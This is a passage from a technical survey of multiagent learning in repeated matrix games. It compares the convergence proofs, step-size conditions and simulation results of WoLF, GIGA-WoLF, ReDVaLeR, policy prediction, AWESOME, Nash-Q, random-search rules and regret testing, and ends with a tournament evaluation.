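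With finite steps, play in matching pennies spirals outward, because each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + 16η²). At a step size of η = 0.01, the distance doubles about every 870 rounds until play reaches an edge. Singh and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink, for example like k^(−2/3) in round k. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, which limits the total outward drift, and the steps themselves have an infinite sum, so play can't stall partway. Singh and colleagues only sketch a proof for this version and give no convergence rate.

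### Win or learn fast

In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) made the orbits shrink by changing only the step size. Under their principle, "win or learn fast" (WoLF), a player takes small steps while winning and large steps while losing. A player counts as winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would.

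For the row player, the difference between these two payoffs is x times its slope. The difference is positive exactly when the slope points away from the centre, so a player moves away from equilibrium when winning and back toward it when losing. WoLF therefore slows every outward movement and speeds up every inward one.

Suppose play in matching pennies starts with the row player at 1/2 and the column player a distance d above it, and that losing steps are twice as large as winning steps. The row player moves away from 1/2 slowly while the column player returns quickly. By the time the column player reaches 1/2, the row player has moved only d/√2, whereas plain gradient ascent would have moved it d. Then the column player moves away slowly while the row player returns quickly, and the column player ends up only d/2 below 1/2. After a full orbit the distance is d/4. In general, each orbit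 multiplies the distance by the square of the ratio of the winning step to the losing step.

Where IGA already converges, the proof depends only on the direction of movement, so changing the step sizes doesn't prevent convergence. The combined rule, WoLF-IGA, therefore converges to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. Only one player needs to use WoLF. If the other used plain IGA, the distance in the example would halve with each orbit.

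The proof assumes that steps are infinitesimal and that each player sees the other's mixed strategy and knows one of its own equilibrium strategies. The last requirement makes WoLF-IGA not uncoupled, because the row player's part of a mixed equilibrium, −b′/u′, depends on the column player's payoffs.

A simpler test, which compares a player's payoff with its equilibrium payoff, can give the wrong answer outside zero-sum games. In one of Bowling's examples, a player earns 1.02, less than its equilibrium payoff. But its equilibrium strategy would earn only 0.7 against the opponent's current strategy, and the player's gradient points away from equilibrium. The simpler test would classify the player as losing and make it move away from equilibrium faster.

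### The practical version

WoLF policy hill-climbing, or WoLF-PHC, needs none of this knowledge. A player sees only its own rewards, so the rule is radically uncoupled in the terminology used here. The player keeps a running estimate of each action's value and, in each round, moves a small amount of probability to the action with the highest estimate. It decides whether it is winning by using these estimates to compare its current strategy with the average of its past strategies, which stands in for the unknown equilibrium.

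No theorem establishes whether this algorithm converges in self-play, so the evidence comes from simulations. In Bowling's experiments on two-player matrix games, the winning step was 1/(20,000 + t), where t is the number of times the player has chosen the action in question, and the losing step was twice as large. Bowling kept the steps small to show the path clearly. The players explored at random 5 per cent of the time. In three-player matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second to match the third, and the third to differ from the first.

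| Game | Players | Losing step ÷ winning step | Rounds plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Both WoLF-PHC | 2 | 1,000,000 | Shrinking oscillations around equilibrium |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Both WoLF-PHC | 2 | 1,000,000 | Inward spiral |
| Rock-paper-scissors | WoLF-PHC against plain hill-climbing | 2 | 1,000,000 | Slower inward spiral |
| Three-player matching pennies | All WoLF-PHC | 2 | 1,000,000 | No convergence |
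| Three-player matching pennies | All WoLF-PHC | 3 | 100,000 | Convergence |

Plain hill-climbing without WoLF circled the equilibrium in both two-player games. Each plot shows a single run, which Bowling describes as typical of many.

Bowling attributes the difficulty of the three-player game to the extra time a change takes to pass through the third player. The eigenvalues of the linear system support this explanation. With payoffs of 1 and −1, they are −4 and 2 ± 3.46i, and the positive real part makes gradient ascent spiral outward even with infinitesimal steps. WoLF then has to counteract an outward motion that does not occur with two players. Bowling suggests letting the ratio of the two step sizes grow without limit, for example with steps of t^(−0.9) and 1/t, but leaves open which games require large ratios.

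Bowling also tested the algorithm on a simple grid soccer game, which is not a matrix game. This test came closer to measuring exploitability. After a million steps of self-play, Bowling froze the learned strategy and trained a challenger against it. An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games, so the frozen strategy's share of wins indicated how far it was from equilibrium. Strategies still oscillated, so Bowling repeated the test at intervals over another 250,000 steps and kept the worst result. Averaged over 50 training runs, WoLF-PHC did better than plain hill-climbing with either the large or the small step, which suggests that it matters when each step size is used. But the challenger also had limited training, so it may have missed weaknesses. Bowling states that none of these results proves convergence.

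### Doing without a known equilibrium

Martin Zinkevich extended gradient ascent to any number of actions in 2003 with an algorithm called GIGA. A player adds η times the vector of its actions' expected payoffs to its strategy, then moves to the nearest probability distribution. Zinkevich proved that GIGA is a no-regret algorithm. With two actions it is the same as IGA, so it still cycles in matching pennies.

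*Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning* (Bowling, 2005) combined the two ideas in GIGA-WoLF. The player keeps a second strategy z as the benchmark for winning. This strategy follows the same gradient with steps one third as large. After each ordinary step, the strategy in use moves towards z by at most the distance z has just moved. With two actions and away from the boundary, the total step is 4η/3 when the gradient points towards z and 2η/3 when it points away. The player no longer needs to know an equilibrium, and the rule is uncoupled again.

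GIGA-WoLF has a finite-time guarantee, but the guarantee is about regret. For a player with n actions and payoffs of at most 1 in absolute value, Bowling's bound on the regret after T rounds is

2√T + n(2√T − 1).

In zero-sum games, this also limits the exploitability gap of the average strategies. In matching pennies, that gap is below 12/√T after T rounds, so it is below 0.1 after 14,400 rounds. The bound does not apply to the strategies played in each round.

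For those strategies, Bowling proved convergence only when GIGA-WoLF plays against GIGA in a two-by-two game, again with infinitesimal steps. The proof follows play through half-orbits and distinguishes cases by where z lies. In each case, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 0.58 after finitely many half-orbits, and the number required depends on how far out z starts. In self-play both players have a moving benchmark, which creates more cases than Bowling found practical to work through.

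The simulations covered cases that the proof did not. In self-play, with gradients estimated from each player's own rewards, GIGA-WoLF appeared to converge in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and a four-by-five zero-sum game. It did not converge in Shapley's game or three-player matching pennies. In both games, however, every player earned more than any fixed strategy would have against the same opponents. Bowling therefore questions whether convergence is desirable in these games, since it would have left every player worse off.

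### More actions, with a known target

In *Performance Bounded Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Interactions*, Banerjee and Peng (2004) set out to prove convergence for any number of players and actions. Their algorithm, ReDVaLeR, is based on the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the average. ReDVaLeR applies the WoLF idea to each action separately, multiplying the action's payoff by 1 + σ if the action's probability is below its equilibrium value and by 1 − σ otherwise. Each player must know its part of the same equilibrium, and payoffs must be non-negative.

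The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a player with action probabilities π(j), equilibrium probabilities π*(j), expected payoffs V(j) and multipliers l(j), the divergence from equilibrium changes at the rate

Σ l(j) (π(j) − π*(j)) V(j).

The general theorem requires σ = 1. The multiplier is then 0 for every action at or above its target and 2 for every action below it, so the remaining terms are all negative if payoffs are positive.

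This argument doesn't depend on how the opponents play or on π* being an equilibrium. With σ = 1, the rule would take a player to any target it was given, so the theorem is weak evidence that players can learn an equilibrium. Banerjee and Peng also had a harder aim, which was to combine convergence with low regret against arbitrary opponents. Low regret requires σ to be close to 0, which conflicts with the convergence theorem. In simulations, a small σ was sometimes enough for convergence. The players converged with σ = 0.0005 in rock-paper-scissors (with 1 added to all payoffs), but Shapley's game required σ to be at least 1/3.

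The later version reconciles the two requirements by letting σ decline over time. Banerjee and Peng, in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, prove that average regret vanishes for any schedule that declines to zero. They also prove that some such schedule leads to equilibrium in self-play if all payoffs are positive and the game has a unique equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. The players keep σ near 1 until everyone is close to equilibrium, then lower it slowly enough that the divergence keeps falling. Each player must still know its own part of the equilibrium. To choose the schedule, it must also know the number of players, the largest number of actions anyone has, the highest payoff in the game and the lowest equilibrium payoff of any player.

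Banerjee and Peng tested this on a version of Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1, using steps of 0.0002 for up to 160,000 rounds, and report the first convergence of a no-regret algorithm in that game. In the simulations, σ fell much faster than the theory prescribes. In a numerical illustration of the proof, σ must stay above 0.9995 for on the order of 1,000 units of continuous time, or about five million rounds at this step size. In the simulations, it fell below 0.75 within 2,000 rounds for the middle settings.

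### Responding to a forecast

Another way to stop the cycling is to respond to where the opponent is going. In the method of Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, each player forecasts the opponent's next strategy by moving it a distance γ along the opponent's own gradient, and then follows its own gradient against that forecast. In matching pennies the system becomes

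dx/dt = 4y − 16γx, dy/dt = −4x − 16γy.

The new terms pull both players towards the centre, and their distance from it shrinks like e^(−16γt). The players don't need to know an equilibrium, but to forecast the opponent's movement they need to know the opponent's gradient, which depends on the opponent's payoffs. Zhang and Lesser proved convergence for a restricted class of games, with infinitesimal steps.

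*Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games* (Song, Wang and Zhang, 2019) replaced infinitesimal steps with finite ones. Its algorithm, gradient ascent with shrinking policy prediction, keeps forecasts within the valid strategies. It also shortens the prediction length γ whenever the players have stopped moving but their forecasts have not, because play could otherwise stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

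They state convergence theorems for all two-by-two games, for some games in which one player has two actions and the other any number, and for a class they call positive semi-definite games, which can have any number of actions. The inequality that defines this last class compares the players' total payoffs at two pairs of strategies with the totals after the column player's two strategies are swapped. Since it must hold for every choice of strategies, it also holds in reverse and is an equality. The class therefore contains only zero-sum games, with or without an extra payoff to each player that depends only on the other player's action and so doesn't affect incentives.

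The conditions on the step size also need correcting. For matching pennies, Song and colleagues require η and γ to be below 1/4, but η = 0.2 with γ = 0.001 meets this requirement and still increases the distance from equilibrium by 28 per cent per round near the centre. Their proof replaces both numbers with the larger of the two, which is valid only when they are equal. With η = γ, the method is the extragradient method, which dates from 1976 and converges in all zero-sum games. It can also be fast. With η = γ = 0.1 in matching pennies, it reduces the distance a hundredfold in about 64 rounds.

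In simulations, the algorithm also converged in Shapley's game within 4,000 rounds, whereas GIGA-WoLF was still cycling after 100,000. This took a prediction length of 3, six times the limit in the theorems. The algorithm failed in three-player matching pennies, where no constant prediction length γ can work. With payoffs of 1 and −1, the linear system has one eigenvalue of 16γ − 4 and two with real part 2 − 8γ. Unless γ is exactly 1/4, one of these expressions is positive and play moves away from equilibrium. At 1/4, any finite step still moves play away from equilibrium.

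### From continuous time to rounds

The WoLF proof gives a speed of convergence in continuous time. If the winning and losing steps in matching pennies are η and 2η, each orbit takes about 1.11 units of time and cuts the distance to equilibrium to a quarter. With a fixed η of 0.001, an orbit takes about 1,110 rounds, and the outward drift from finite steps undoes only about 2 per cent of the progress.

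However, the speed and the safe step size both depend on the payoffs. Shrinking the steps over time avoids the need to choose a safe size, but the speed then depends even more on the payoffs. If η is 1/k in round k, each tenfold increase in the number of rounds advances continuous time by only 2.3 units. In matching pennies, this reduces the distance by a factor of about 18. If all payoffs were a tenth as large, it would reduce the distance by only a quarter.

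In some games, no bound on convergence time can hold for all starting points. Suppose both players in the coordination game use gradient ascent with η = 0.001 and start just above p = q = 1/2. Their distance from the mixed equilibrium then grows by 2 per cent per round. If they start 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ above one half, after 1,000 rounds they are at about p = q = 0.75, where each could gain 1.25 by switching to A. Every such path converges, but for any larger number of rounds, there is a closer starting point with the same result. WoLF and policy prediction have the same problem, because they also move away from the mixed equilibrium slowly when they start near it.

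The proof must also handle the boundary, because the linear system no longer describes the motion once a probability reaches 0 or 1. The proof then has to follow play along the edge until it leaves again. With two actions, the square has only four edges, so the proof can go through every case. With more actions, the set of strategies has many more faces, and play can move between them in many different orders. The zero-sum proof of Song and colleagues avoids this problem by showing that the distance to equilibrium never increases. It also bounds the sum of the squared movements over all rounds, so at least one of the first T rounds has a movement of order 1/√T or less. Song and colleagues use this sum only to prove convergence in the limit, but similar arguments later yielded rates for extragradient and optimistic gradient methods.

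All the convergence proofs in this section also assume exact gradients, but a player who sees only its own rewards has to estimate them. In matching pennies, when the opponent shows heads with probability 0.51, the expected payoffs of heads and tails differ by 0.04, while each reward is 1 or −1. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 5,000 trials of each action, and the opponent's strategy may change in the meantime. If the opponent's probability of heads is 0.501, the same relative precision takes 100 times as many trials.

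## Limit proofs for every finite game: computing an equilibrium or searching at random

Unlike the gradient learners, several learning rules have proofs that cover all or almost all finite games, because the proofs don't depend on how strategies move. Under some of these rules, the players compute an equilibrium and play it, while under others they try strategies at random until nobody wants to change. The proofs are all correct, but reaching equilibrium requires either computing it or searching for a very long time.

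### AWESOME

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME*, set two minimum requirements for a learning algorithm. It should learn a best response to opponents whose strategies are fixed, and it should converge to a Nash equilibrium in self-play. WoLF-IGA does both, but only for two players with two actions each, visible mixed strategies and infinitesimal steps. AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") does both in every finite game, and players need to see only each other's actions. However, they must know the whole payoff table, and before the first round they must all compute the same equilibrium. Play then proceeds in epochs, which are blocks of rounds:

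1. Each player plays its part of the precomputed equilibrium for one epoch.
2. After the epoch, each player compares everyone's action frequencies, including its own, with the equilibrium probabilities. If they are all close enough, the players continue with the equilibrium for a longer epoch and a stricter test.
3. If any frequency is too far off, each player picks an action at random and plays it throughout the next epoch.
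4. After each further epoch, a player switches to another action if that action would have earned clearly more against the frequencies it has just seen.
5. If anyone's frequencies change too much from one epoch to the next, all players forget the history and return to step 1.

Players test their own frequencies as well as their opponents' so that they all restart at the same time.

Even a fair coin sometimes produces odd frequencies, so tests with a fixed length and tolerance would keep raising false alarms forever. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an action's frequency over N rounds differs from its probability by more than ε is at most 1/(4Nε²). Epochs must therefore lengthen fast enough for these chances to have a finite sum. If the tolerance in epoch t is 0.1/t, the schedule from Conitzer and Sandholm's existence proof gives matching pennies a first epoch of 800 rounds and a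 tenth of about 5.8 million. After each restart, the players then have at least a 0.32 chance of staying with the equilibrium forever. The chance that they stop restarting without converging is zero, so the strategies they use converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

The players may end up at a different equilibrium from the one they computed. Suppose they computed the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game with payoffs of 10. After a false alarm, each picks A or B at random. If the choices match, neither player ever has a reason to switch, and both earn 10 instead of the mixed equilibrium's average of 5.

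In self-play, AWESOME players are already at equilibrium in the first round, and the tests can only move them away from it. The theorem shows that one algorithm can combine equilibrium in self-play with best responses to fixed opponents, but it is not evidence that players can find an equilibrium through play. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge this and explain that the uncertainty in their setting is about the opponent's algorithm. They leave the speed of convergence open and assume that players can compute the initial equilibrium, although later hardness results suggest that this can take exponential time in large games.

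### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also put an equilibrium solver inside the learner, but their agents do not know the payoffs in advance. A stochastic game has several states, and the joint action determines both the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. For each agent i, state s and joint action a, the algorithm keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the agent's present and future payoff. After a move from s to s′ that pays agent i an amount rᵢ, the update is

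Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)].

α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future payoffs. To get Vᵢ(s′), the agents treat the current Q-values in s′ as the payoff table of a matrix game, compute a Nash equilibrium of that game, and take agent i's payoff in it. Each agent must therefore track the other agents' Q-values as well as its own.

A repeated matrix game has only one state. In the limit, the term for future payoffs adds the same amount to every entry of an agent's table, so the agent's incentives don't change. Nash-Q is then, in effect, estimating the payoff table and computing an equilibrium from it.

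Hu and Wellman's convergence proof requires every matrix game that arises during learning to have an equilibrium that is either a global optimum, which gives every agent its highest possible payoff, or a saddle point, at which no agent would lose if the others deviated. The agents must use the same type throughout. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) say a game is extremely unlikely to meet this condition, because the condition applies to all the intermediate estimates as well as to the true payoffs.

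Shapley's game illustrates the difficulty. Its equilibrium is a saddle point because a player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 earns 1 whatever the opponent does. If the estimate of one of the row player's payoffs is slightly wrong, the row player still plays each action with probability 1/3 in equilibrium. But its estimated payoff now depends on the opponent's action, so some deviation by the opponent would lower that payoff. Even the smallest error removes the saddle point, and estimates contain errors throughout learning.

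The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two grid games whose intermediate matrix games violated the condition. Learning always converged in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

Multiple equilibria also cause a problem after learning ends. Suppose two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If the row player's solver returns the equilibrium at A and the column player's solver returns the one at B, both players earn nothing. Shoham and colleagues point out that the players would need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and ask why one would then use learning for coordination.

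Newer versions of Nash-Q have finite-time guarantees. In *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023) study games played in episodes of H steps, where d features describe each combination of state and joint action. They measure error as the most that any agent could gain in an episode by switching to a best response to the others' current policies. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this error averages at most ε over d³H⁵/ε² episodes, which is only H times the corresponding bound for a single agent. The proof does not assume Hu and Wellman's special equilibria, because it bounds only the average error and the policies don't have to settle on one equilibrium.

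For games small enough to store as a table, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo report a tighter bound that Liu and colleagues proved in 2021. With one state and one step, the bound is about mn/ε² rounds for two players with m and n actions, or 3,600 rounds for a three-by-three game with ε = 0.05. This matches the number of rounds one would expect to need to estimate nine payoffs from about 1/ε² samples each. The table has an entry for every joint action, so its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

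In two-player games, then, learning takes little data, and the hard part is computing the equilibrium. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo's algorithm calls an equilibrium solver repeatedly in every episode, and their bound doesn't count the time this takes. The algorithm also assumes access to every player's estimates. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) classes most algorithms of this kind as ways of computing equilibria rather than as dynamics that self-interested agents would naturally adopt.

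Convergence proofs for Nash-Q remain conditional. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives conditional guarantees for the tabular version and checks the learned strategies with a limited search for profitable deviations. Finding one shows that the strategies are not an equilibrium, but finding none doesn't prove that they are.

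### Remembering two rounds

Players who know only their own payoffs cannot compute an equilibrium, but they can search for one at random. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, the simplest of this kind, every player sees everyone's actions. If no player changed actions between the last two rounds and a player's own action was a best response to the others' actions, the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random.

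Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all repeat it forever. From any other situation, they have a positive chance of getting there within three rounds. So in every finite game that has a pure equilibrium, the players almost surely play one in every round from some point on. ("Almost surely" and "with probability 1" mean the same.)

Remembering only one round is not enough. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this with the following game, whose only pure equilibrium is C against C.

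| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player is already playing a best response. That player has to repeat its action because it doesn't know the other player's payoffs, which might make the current cell the only equilibrium, and then moving away would be a mistake. So only one player can move at a time, and when exactly one of them plays C, that player is the one who can move. They therefore never reach C against C from any other cell. With two rounds of memory, the players can use an immediate repetition as a signal to check for a best response, and can otherwise move freely.

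The search is quick in small games but slow in large ones. In an m-by-n game with one pure equilibrium, the players must hit that cell twice in a row by chance, which takes roughly (mn)² rounds, or about 10,000 for a ten-by-ten game. A game with twenty players who have two actions each has about a million cells, so the search takes about a trillion rounds.

### Mixed equilibria and finite memory

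For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell replace single rounds with blocks of K rounds. If the last K rounds exactly repeat the K rounds before them, each player checks whether its action frequencies in the block are close to a best response to the others' frequencies. If so, it continues the pattern. Otherwise, it randomises. Each player's long-run action frequencies then almost surely converge to its part of an ε-equilibrium.

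This does not ensure that the frequencies of joint actions are close to those of an equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose the repeating block is heads against heads, then tails against tails. Both players show heads half the time, so both pass the test and continue the pattern forever. But the coins match in every round, so the column player always loses. To prevent this, Hart and Mas-Colell use a longer memory and let each player occasionally delay its pattern by one round at random. The frequencies of joint actions then converge almost surely to those of an ε-equilibrium.

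Even then, the mixed strategies in use do not converge. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule with a fixed, finite recall of past actions can make them converge in every game when ε is small. At a mixed equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, any sequence of actions will eventually occur, including a long run of the same combination of actions. A player who remembers only that run cannot tell whether the game has a mixed equilibrium or a pure one at that combination, and the two cases require different behaviour.

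Players avoid this problem if they have a finite memory that they can use as they like. Once a block has repeated and everyone has continued the pattern for one more round, the players stop updating their memory. From then on, each player chooses actions at random, with the same frequencies as its own actions in the stored block. Under this rule, the players' mixed strategies converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium in every finite game with payoffs below a known bound.

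The rule is unusable because a block takes too long to repeat. For a three-by-three game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, blocks of 240 rounds are sufficient by Hart and Mas-Colell's proof. The chance that random play exactly repeats a given block is then 9⁻²⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²²⁹. Shorter blocks might be enough, but even for 20 rounds the chance is only about 10⁻¹⁹.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young designed regret testing for players who see only their own payoffs. Each player chooses a mixed strategy from a fine grid and keeps it for a long period of s rounds. In a small fraction λ of these rounds, it instead picks an action uniformly at random. At the end of the period, the player compares its average payoff in the ordinary rounds with the average that each action earned in the random ones. If some action did better by more than a tolerance τ, the player draws a new strategy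 at random from the grid, with a positive chance of drawing each one. Otherwise, it keeps its current strategy.

The players cannot reach a mixed equilibrium one at a time. In matching pennies, if only one player shows heads half the time, that player alone has regret, so it gives up its equilibrium strategy. To reach equilibrium, both players must redraw after the same test and land near their equilibrium strategies.

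The players cannot tell when they are near equilibrium, so they sometimes leave it by mistake. The proof compares how often they find equilibrium with how often they leave it. If at least one player could gain more than 2τ by changing strategy, the chance that someone redraws after a test is greater than one half. If neither could gain more than τ/2, that chance falls exponentially with the test length s. Longer tests therefore keep the players near equilibrium for many more test periods, while the number of tests they need to find it stays bounded.

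If only one player is dissatisfied, however, its redraws must eventually make the other dissatisfied too. This could take too long if the other player has a strategy that is almost optimal whatever the first player does. Foster and Young's basic theorem therefore requires the tolerance to be small relative to a property of the game that the players may not know.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only an ε-equilibrium with high probability at each sufficiently late time. The annealed version gradually tightens all the parameters and works for every two-player game. Its strategies converge in probability to the set of Nash equilibria, meaning the chance that they are more than any given distance from the set goes to zero. In a single run, the players may still move away from the set infinitely often.

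Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, strengthened this to almost sure convergence for any number of players. In their version, players occasionally redraw even when satisfied. As the parameters tighten, players search only near their current strategies unless their regret is large. In almost every finite game, the strategies in use then converge almost surely to a single Nash equilibrium. The exceptions are degenerate games. Players can avoid these by adding a small random amount to each of their own payoffs at the start, which gives almost sure convergence to an ε-equilibrium in every finite game. The players must use the same parameters and start and end their test periods together, but they don't need to see each other's actions.

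| Rule | Games covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AWESOME | All, if players know the game and share an equilibrium | Strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 |
| Nash-Q | Those that meet Hu and Wellman's condition throughout learning | Q-values converge in the limit |
| Two-round recall | All with a pure equilibrium | Players almost surely play a pure equilibrium from some round on |
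| Finite recall with random delays | All | Joint action frequencies converge almost surely to those of an ε-equilibrium |
| Finite memory | All | Strategies converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium |
| Regret testing | Two-player, with an exclusion | ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1−ε at each late time |
| Annealed regret testing | All two-player | Strategies converge in probability to the set of equilibria |
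| Germano and Lugosi's version | Almost all | Strategies converge almost surely to one equilibrium |
| The same with perturbed payoffs | All | Strategies converge almost surely to an ε-equilibrium |

The random-search results do not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem of 2003, which concerns deterministic rules in continuous time.

### How long the search takes

If two players have m and n actions, their mixed strategies have m−1 and n−1 free probabilities. In a game with isolated mixed equilibria, an ε-equilibrium requires each of these probabilities to be within order ε of its equilibrium value. Players who redraw their strategies at random therefore reach an ε-equilibrium on any given draw with probability of order ε^((m−1)+(n−1)). For a three-by-three game and ε = 0.05, that is 1 in 20⁴, or 160,000 draws on average.

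Players must also test each draw. Suppose, generously, that they can see what every action would have earned in every round. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, a test of 10,000 rounds then estimates each regret with a standard error of at most 0.01, so players can reliably detect a regret of 0.05.

| Actions per player | Joint draws for ε = 0.05 | Rounds with 10,000 per test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4 million |
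| 3 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

A computer could finish the three-by-three search in a reasonable time, but people or firms could not. The ten-by-ten search would take about 80 billion years at a billion rounds per second.

These figures ignore constants, which can reduce the number of draws needed. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the probability is about 9ε⁴, so the players need about 18,000 draws, whereas fictitious play brings average strategies to the same accuracy in about 200 rounds. The draw counts also include only draws in which both players change their strategies, and often only one does.

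The proven bounds are far worse. For a three-by-three game and ε = 0.05, Foster and Young's conditions require a tolerance of about 0.00005, experiments in about 3 of every million rounds, and tests of about 2 × 10²⁰ rounds. At a billion rounds per second, one test would last 6,000 years. Their proof counts only the chance of hitting one particular pair of strategies on a grid with about 35 billion strategies per player. The resulting upper bound on the expected search time is about 10⁵³ rounds. The actual time is probably much shorter, because the conditions are sufficient and nobody has shown that they are necessary.

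Germano and Lugosi estimate that their method needs on the order of (1/ε)^C rounds to be at an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1−ε. The exponent C depends on the game and grows at least in proportion to the players' total number of actions. They note that for approximate correlated equilibria, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, attribute the exponential convergence time of these methods to their search of the whole strategy space.

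### Whether this is learning

Players who draw strategies at random until one passes a test have arguably not learned anything, and Hart and Mas-Colell largely agree. They describe their rules as forms of exhaustive search and contrast them with the more natural adaptive rules that lead to correlated equilibria. They also argue that their results require free experimentation, since even a ban on playing the currently worst action would rule out convergence in some games. With two actions per player, such a ban forces everyone to play a best response to the last round, and in a three-player version of matching pennies those responses cycle forever.

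Foster and Young defend regret testing as a combination of two plausible elements, inertia and occasional wide search, rather than as a literal description of behaviour. They also point out that redraws need not be uniform. A player could usually switch to the action that did best in the last test and draw a random strategy only occasionally. This looks more like learning, and it might well be faster in games with pure equilibria. But the proof relies only on the smallest probability that any strategy has of being drawn, which this change reduces, so favouring the best action contributes nothing to the guarantee.

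Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, also objects that self-interested players would not want to use such rules. In this game, the row player does better with Top whatever the column player does, and the only equilibrium is Top against Right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Suppose the row player's payoffs for Bottom were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9. Bottom would then be the better action, and the only equilibrium would be Bottom against Left. An uncoupled column player can tell the two games apart only through the row player's behaviour. So if the row player in the original game behaves as if it had the higher payoffs, the column player learns to play Left, and the row player earns 15 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 13.

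Schipper uses examples like this to study uncoupled rules that lead to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. The paper proves that no such rule is a best response to itself when players care about their long-run payoffs averaged over all games. The result also holds for two-by-two games alone. AWESOME isn't uncoupled, but the same trick works against it. If the row player always plays Bottom, the column player learns to play Left, because of AWESOME's guarantee against fixed opponents.

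## Tournaments of learning algorithms on repeated matrix games

Researchers run tournaments to find out how learning algorithms perform after a finite number of rounds and against other kinds of learners. In a tournament, every algorithm plays every other one on a large sample of games.

Before 2008, most experiments with learning algorithms in repeated games were small, and researchers usually ran them to promote a new algorithm. Conitzer and Sandholm, for example, tested AWESOME on two games for 2,500 rounds. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) instead compared a range of existing algorithms on a common set of games.

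### Eleven algorithms on 600 games

The line-up included fictitious play, AWESOME, GIGA-WoLF and RV, the later version of Banerjee and Peng's algorithm. An algorithm called "determined" computes the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff and always plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. "Meta" switches between a fixed strategy of that kind, an algorithm related to fictitious play, and the maximin strategy, which maximizes the payoff a player is guaranteed whatever the opponent does. Two versions of minimax-Q estimate the payoffs and play the maximin strategy of the estimated game. The line-up also included a noisy gradient method and a player that acted at random.

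The eleventh algorithm was Q-learning, which comes from single-agent reinforcement learning. It keeps a running estimate of the value of each of its own actions and usually plays the action with the highest estimate. It does not model the opponent.

Zawadzki and colleagues drew 600 games from thirteen generators, each producing one type of game, such as price competition or voting. Each player had between two and ten actions, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every ordered pair of algorithms played every game once, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the researchers analysed only the last 10,000 to give the algorithms time to settle.

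Q-learning earned the most, with an average of 0.714 per round. RV earned 0.710, not significantly less, and both earned significantly more than all the others. The random player earned 0.480. Q-learning was best, or statistically tied for best, on ten of the thirteen generators.

Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, at 0.008 per round, and zero regret in 89.5 per cent of its runs. Unlike GIGA-WoLF and RV, it has no regret guarantee, but it had less regret than either after 100,000 rounds.

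At the other extreme, in 440 runs some algorithm had an average regret of 1, meaning it chose exactly the wrong action in every recorded round. In almost half of these runs, fictitious play, AWESOME or meta played itself in a dispersion game, which rewards players for choosing different actions. Both copies kept switching at the same moment and choosing the same action again, like the best-response players in the coordination game who never matched.

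Zawadzki and colleagues also treated the choice of algorithm as a one-round game, in which the payoff of algorithm A against algorithm B is A's average reward in their matches. They resampled their data to see which results were robust. Both players choosing Q-learning was an equilibrium in 90.2 per cent of the resampled games.

The ranking depends on the parameter settings as well as on the algorithms. Zawadzki and colleagues took most parameters from the literature without tuning them. Bowling had chosen GIGA-WoLF's step sizes to produce smooth curves in experiments ten times as long. Q-learning has only three parameters, all easy to set, and the researchers suggest that this may partly explain its success.

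### Testing whether play has settled

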